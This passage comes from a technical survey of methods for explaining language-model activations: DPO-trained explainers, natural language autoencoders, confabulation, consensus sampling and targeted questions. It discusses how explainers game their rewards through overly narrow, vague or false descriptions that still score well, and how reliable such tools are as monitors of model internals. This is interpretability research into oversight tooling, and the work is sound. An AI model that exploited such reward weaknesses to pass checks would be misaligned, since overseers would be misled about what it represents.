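where $s$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the explainer before this round, and $\beta$ controls how far the new explainer can move away from it. In a second round, the improved explainer writes new descriptions, usually for the same features, and the process repeats.

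This reward can correct errors that averaging over labels can't, because it depends on whether text generated from an explanation activates the feature. Even if the labelling model wrote "places and locations" for most French-city features, the phrase wouldn't earn a higher reward for being common.

But DPO can only favor descriptions that the explainer already writes. If the explainer writes the right one 5% of the time, six attempts will include it only 26% of the time. He and colleagues also drop every feature for which all six descriptions score below a threshold, so the features that the explainer describes worst get no direct correction.

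The test of the final explainer used 300 held-out features per layer. A language model wrote ten sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. The table also includes Neuronpedia descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the one that wrote the default descriptions.

| Model and layer | Default description | Claude's description | Trained explainer |
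|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6% | 44.4% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 18.8% | 26.6% |

On the two smaller models, Claude's descriptions alone achieve 76% to 89% of the explainer's gain over the default, so a developer could get most of this improvement by paying for better labels. This is a little surprising because Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's descriptions were barely better than those of GPT-4o mini. Newer labelling models may be better at the task, or Neuronpedia may have prompted them differently.

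The explainer has an advantage on this test because the test closely resembles its training reward, although He and colleagues used different prompts for the two. The output test is more independent of that reward. In it, a judge matches a description to text written while the feature is amplified. The explainer beat the default descriptions by 4 to 15 points on the output test, although it wasn't trained to describe effects on the output.

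The ablations suggest that the original labels, though noisy, still matter. He et al. compared two ways of dividing 15,000 features of Gemma-2-9B between label imitation and two rounds of feedback. Imitating 10,000 labels and using the other 5,000 features in both rounds worked better than imitating 5,000 labels and using 5,000 new features in each round.

The reward also favours narrow descriptions. If the description is just "Paris", all four texts will activate the French-city feature, and the score won't show that Lyon is missing. Taking the highest activation also lets broad descriptions score well. Suppose a text written from "places and locations" has a 20% chance of naming a French city. At least one of four such texts will then name one 59% of the time, and the broad description can score as well as the right one. Averaging the four activations would give the broad description a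 much lower score.

He and colleagues observed this narrowing when they varied the number of descriptions per feature from two to ten. With more descriptions to choose from, the selected ones were better at activating the feature but worse on the output test. For example, the description of the feature for the Dart programming language lists a specific file, a class and several other terms. A sentence packed with those terms activated the feature at 135.5, well above the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded for it, 80.6. A reader may learn less from such a description about what the feature does in ordinary text.

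Measured activations give a usable signal, but a language-model judge may not. Bauer and colleagues tried DPO on question-answering explainers with a language model as the judge, but training was unstable and often collapsed into repetitive answers. They also tried reinforcement learning with a written rubric, which improved some evaluations and worsened others. They thought the main obstacle was getting the judge to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

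### Rewarding descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt

A full activation has no single feature whose strength could serve as a score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reward a description if a second model can recover the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$, which turns the text back into a vector. Both train to reduce

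$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the verbaliser's texts, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts for each activation, and training makes the texts with lower reconstruction error more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser's starting point keeps the texts readable.

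This method addresses missing labels directly. In the earlier example, the activation at "hearing" was $5v_A + 3v_B + 2v_C + v_D$, leaving out the constant part. We assume that the four directions are perpendicular and have length one, and that the reconstructor recovers the strength of every feature the text names.

| Features named | Share of the squared length recovered |
|---|---|
| A | 64% |
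| A and B | 87% |
| A, B and C | 97% |
| all four | 100% |

Leaving out a strong feature lowers the reward a lot, while leaving out a weak one barely changes it. The reward also makes the verbaliser combine several features in one text, which one-of-many sampling does not. Because the reward doesn't use a dictionary, it can also credit information that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

Reconstruction also discourages description collisions. If five equally common, perpendicular directions share the description "places and locations", the reconstructor can do no better than return their average, which recovers only 20% of the squared length. Five distinct descriptions would let it recover everything, even if they were false. If the verbaliser always writes "names of months" for $v_D$, the reconstructor learns to map that phrase to $v_D$, and the false description works as well as "newspaper prose".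 For the same reason, two features with swapped descriptions can be reconstructed perfectly.

The verbaliser's words stay close to their normal meanings mainly because its training starts with supervision. Without this stage, it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This stage typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60% and 80%. The method therefore begins with another model's guesses about what the network is thinking, although it is often called unsupervised.

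Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, deliberately corrupted those guesses. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its guesses, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of outputs within 200 steps. Neither addition helped identify the activation, and both took up space in a text limited to 150 tokens.

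Falsehoods that depended on the input survived. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for statements that were related to each snippet but false, and trained a second NLA from that start:

| Starting labels | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's ordinary guesses | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

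The two NLAs reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one is about ten times as plausible as the other. Accurate content may explain part of this, because even the false statements usually quoted the snippet's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about that word, still explained 67% of the variance. The experiment also used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Even so, the result matches the prediction for $v_D$ that reconstruction can preserve a wrong description if the description varies reliably with the activation.

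Researchers disagree about whether false claims become more common during training. On Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input text, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. At the end of training, the source text contradicted or failed to support 78% to 84% of the claims. These figures overstate how many claims are false about the activation, because a correct claim about what the network predicts next may have no support in the text so far.

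Claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner quote figures for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA showing that 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. So an output about the "hearing" sentence might be right that a court case is under way but wrong about the city.

Reconstruction quality is a poor measure of whether individual claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, losing true claims worsened reconstruction more than losing false ones, but only on average. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the true account of an activation always scored better than accounts of other activations, but it scored better than fluent versions of itself with one to four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Such a falsified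 version moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, compared with 23.86 degrees for the account of a different activation. A reward based on reconstruction therefore penalises the verbaliser very little for a single false claim.

Cycle-consistent Activation Oracles, an independent version of the same idea, start from different labels. Lek and colleagues describe first training the verbaliser on LatentQA-style questions and on predicting nearby text, then using reinforcement learning to reward text from which the activation can be recovered. This avoids using another model's guesses about the network's internal state, but the reward has the same weakness. For the activation at "hearing", the text "a judge in Nice adjourned the trial" could score nearly as high as an accurate account, because it would probably put a language model into a similar state. Zhang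 and Turner cite this experiment, too, as finding that most claims were implausible.

Lek and colleagues tried to fix the reward. They point out that the usual reconstruction error depends only on the average of the activations that fit a text. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, and a text rules out north and south. East and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's guess doesn't improve and the text gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. Narrowing the options to east and west then helps it recover the original. On the three open models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims to between 61% and 73%, with similar usefulness overall, but it still doesn't check whether a claim is true.

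A factual check addresses whether an explanation's claims are true, at least those about the input text. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about Qwen 3.6-27B, adds a reward for named entities that exactly match the source. It reports that the model learned to name entities truthfully while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. However, exact matching would reject a correct name spelled differently.

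*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a language model judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Adding this reward for the last fifty steps of training substantially improved accuracy. When it was used throughout training, the outputs became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false. The reward can therefore bring back the overly general descriptions that reconstruction would discourage. Neither check covers claims about the network's own reasoning, because the source text doesn't show whether they are true.

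### Keeping only answers that agree

In consensus sampling, the user asks an unmodified explainer the same question several times and accepts an answer only if most samples agree. Bauer and colleagues tested this on models that hide a secret word. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they took ten samples and required at least 80% of them to agree, they kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers to those were right.

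Out of 1,000 items, the rule would return about 194 answers, of which 183 would be right. Without it, giving a single answer to every item would produce 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The rule removes nearly all the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones, which is worthwhile for someone who needs a few reliable facts.

Checking whether samples agree works here because each item has one right answer. If the explainer gives that answer 90% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of ten samples will agree on it. If it guesses evenly among 20 words, the chance that at least eight agree is below one in ten million.

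One-of-many sampling breaks the rule. A perfectly trained explainer with 50 equally weighted, distinct descriptions gives each a probability of 0.02. The probability that at least eight of ten samples name the same one is

$$50\sum_{j=8}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\,0.98^{\,10-j} \approx 6\times10^{-11}$$

or about one in 18 billion. The rule would return almost nothing, although every single sample is true. Sampling at a low temperature could produce agreement, but mostly on vague descriptions that several features share, such as "places and locations".

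Counting repeats over many samples works better when an explainer produces a mixture of true and invented descriptions. Suppose half of its probability is spread evenly over the 50 true descriptions and the other half evenly over 500 invented ones. In 1,000 samples, each true description would appear about ten times and each invented one about once. Keeping every description that appears at least five times would return about 49 true descriptions and two invented ones. The drawback is that this takes 1,000 samples for a single activation.

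Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a kind of repetition that takes less compute. They run the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and check which claims recur, since recurring claims are more often true. Bauer and colleagues suggest building training questions from topics that recur across many NLA outputs for the same activation. This could supply better labels for full activations, but nobody seems to have tried it.

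None of these counts can detect an error that the explainer learned from its labels. Given $v_D$ alone, an explainer that has memorised the wrong description will write "names of months" ten times out of ten. The explainer that kept giving the stock answers "10" and "12" to sums might well have passed a test of agreement too. Consensus removes answers that vary at random, so it is most useful after another method has dealt with systematic label errors.

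### Asking about one aspect

Consensus sampling needs a single right answer, and asking a specific question can restore one. For the activation at "hearing", the open request "describe this activation" has four possible targets, while "What kind of legal event is this?" has one. A question that is too broad still has several right answers. If five of 50 active features concern places and each has its own description, asking which places are involved leaves five answers at 20% each, and ten samples would reach 80% agreement only about once in 2,500 attempts.

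Training on questions also means that a missing label no longer implies an absent concept. An answer about the legal event doesn't count against Lyon or the delay, because the question didn't ask about them. A developer with an SAE could also write yes/no questions about both active and inactive features. Over time, the "Yes" answers would cover the whole active set, and the "No" answers would teach the explainer to reject concepts that aren't there. Wrong feature descriptions would still cause errors. For example, Feature D would generate the question "Does this involve names of months?" with the target "Yes".

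The wording of a question can mislead an explainer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned explainers on LatentQA's questions and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered their scores by up to ten percentage points. When they asked about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, one explainer invented a reason involving memorable brand names. They find such inventions harder to spot than those of an NLA, because the question gives the explainer something plausible to build on. To check for this, a user can ask the same question about an activation from an unrelated text. Bauer and colleagues included a similar swap in their rubric for reinforcement learning.

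Giving an explainer more activations may let it answer questions it can't answer from one, without any change to the labels. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original Activation Oracle why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Invented details also became rarer as they supplied more positions.

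Finally, a user has to know what to ask. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The NLA's outputs mentioned Russian well before the reply began and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. They doubt they would have thought of the right question in advance.
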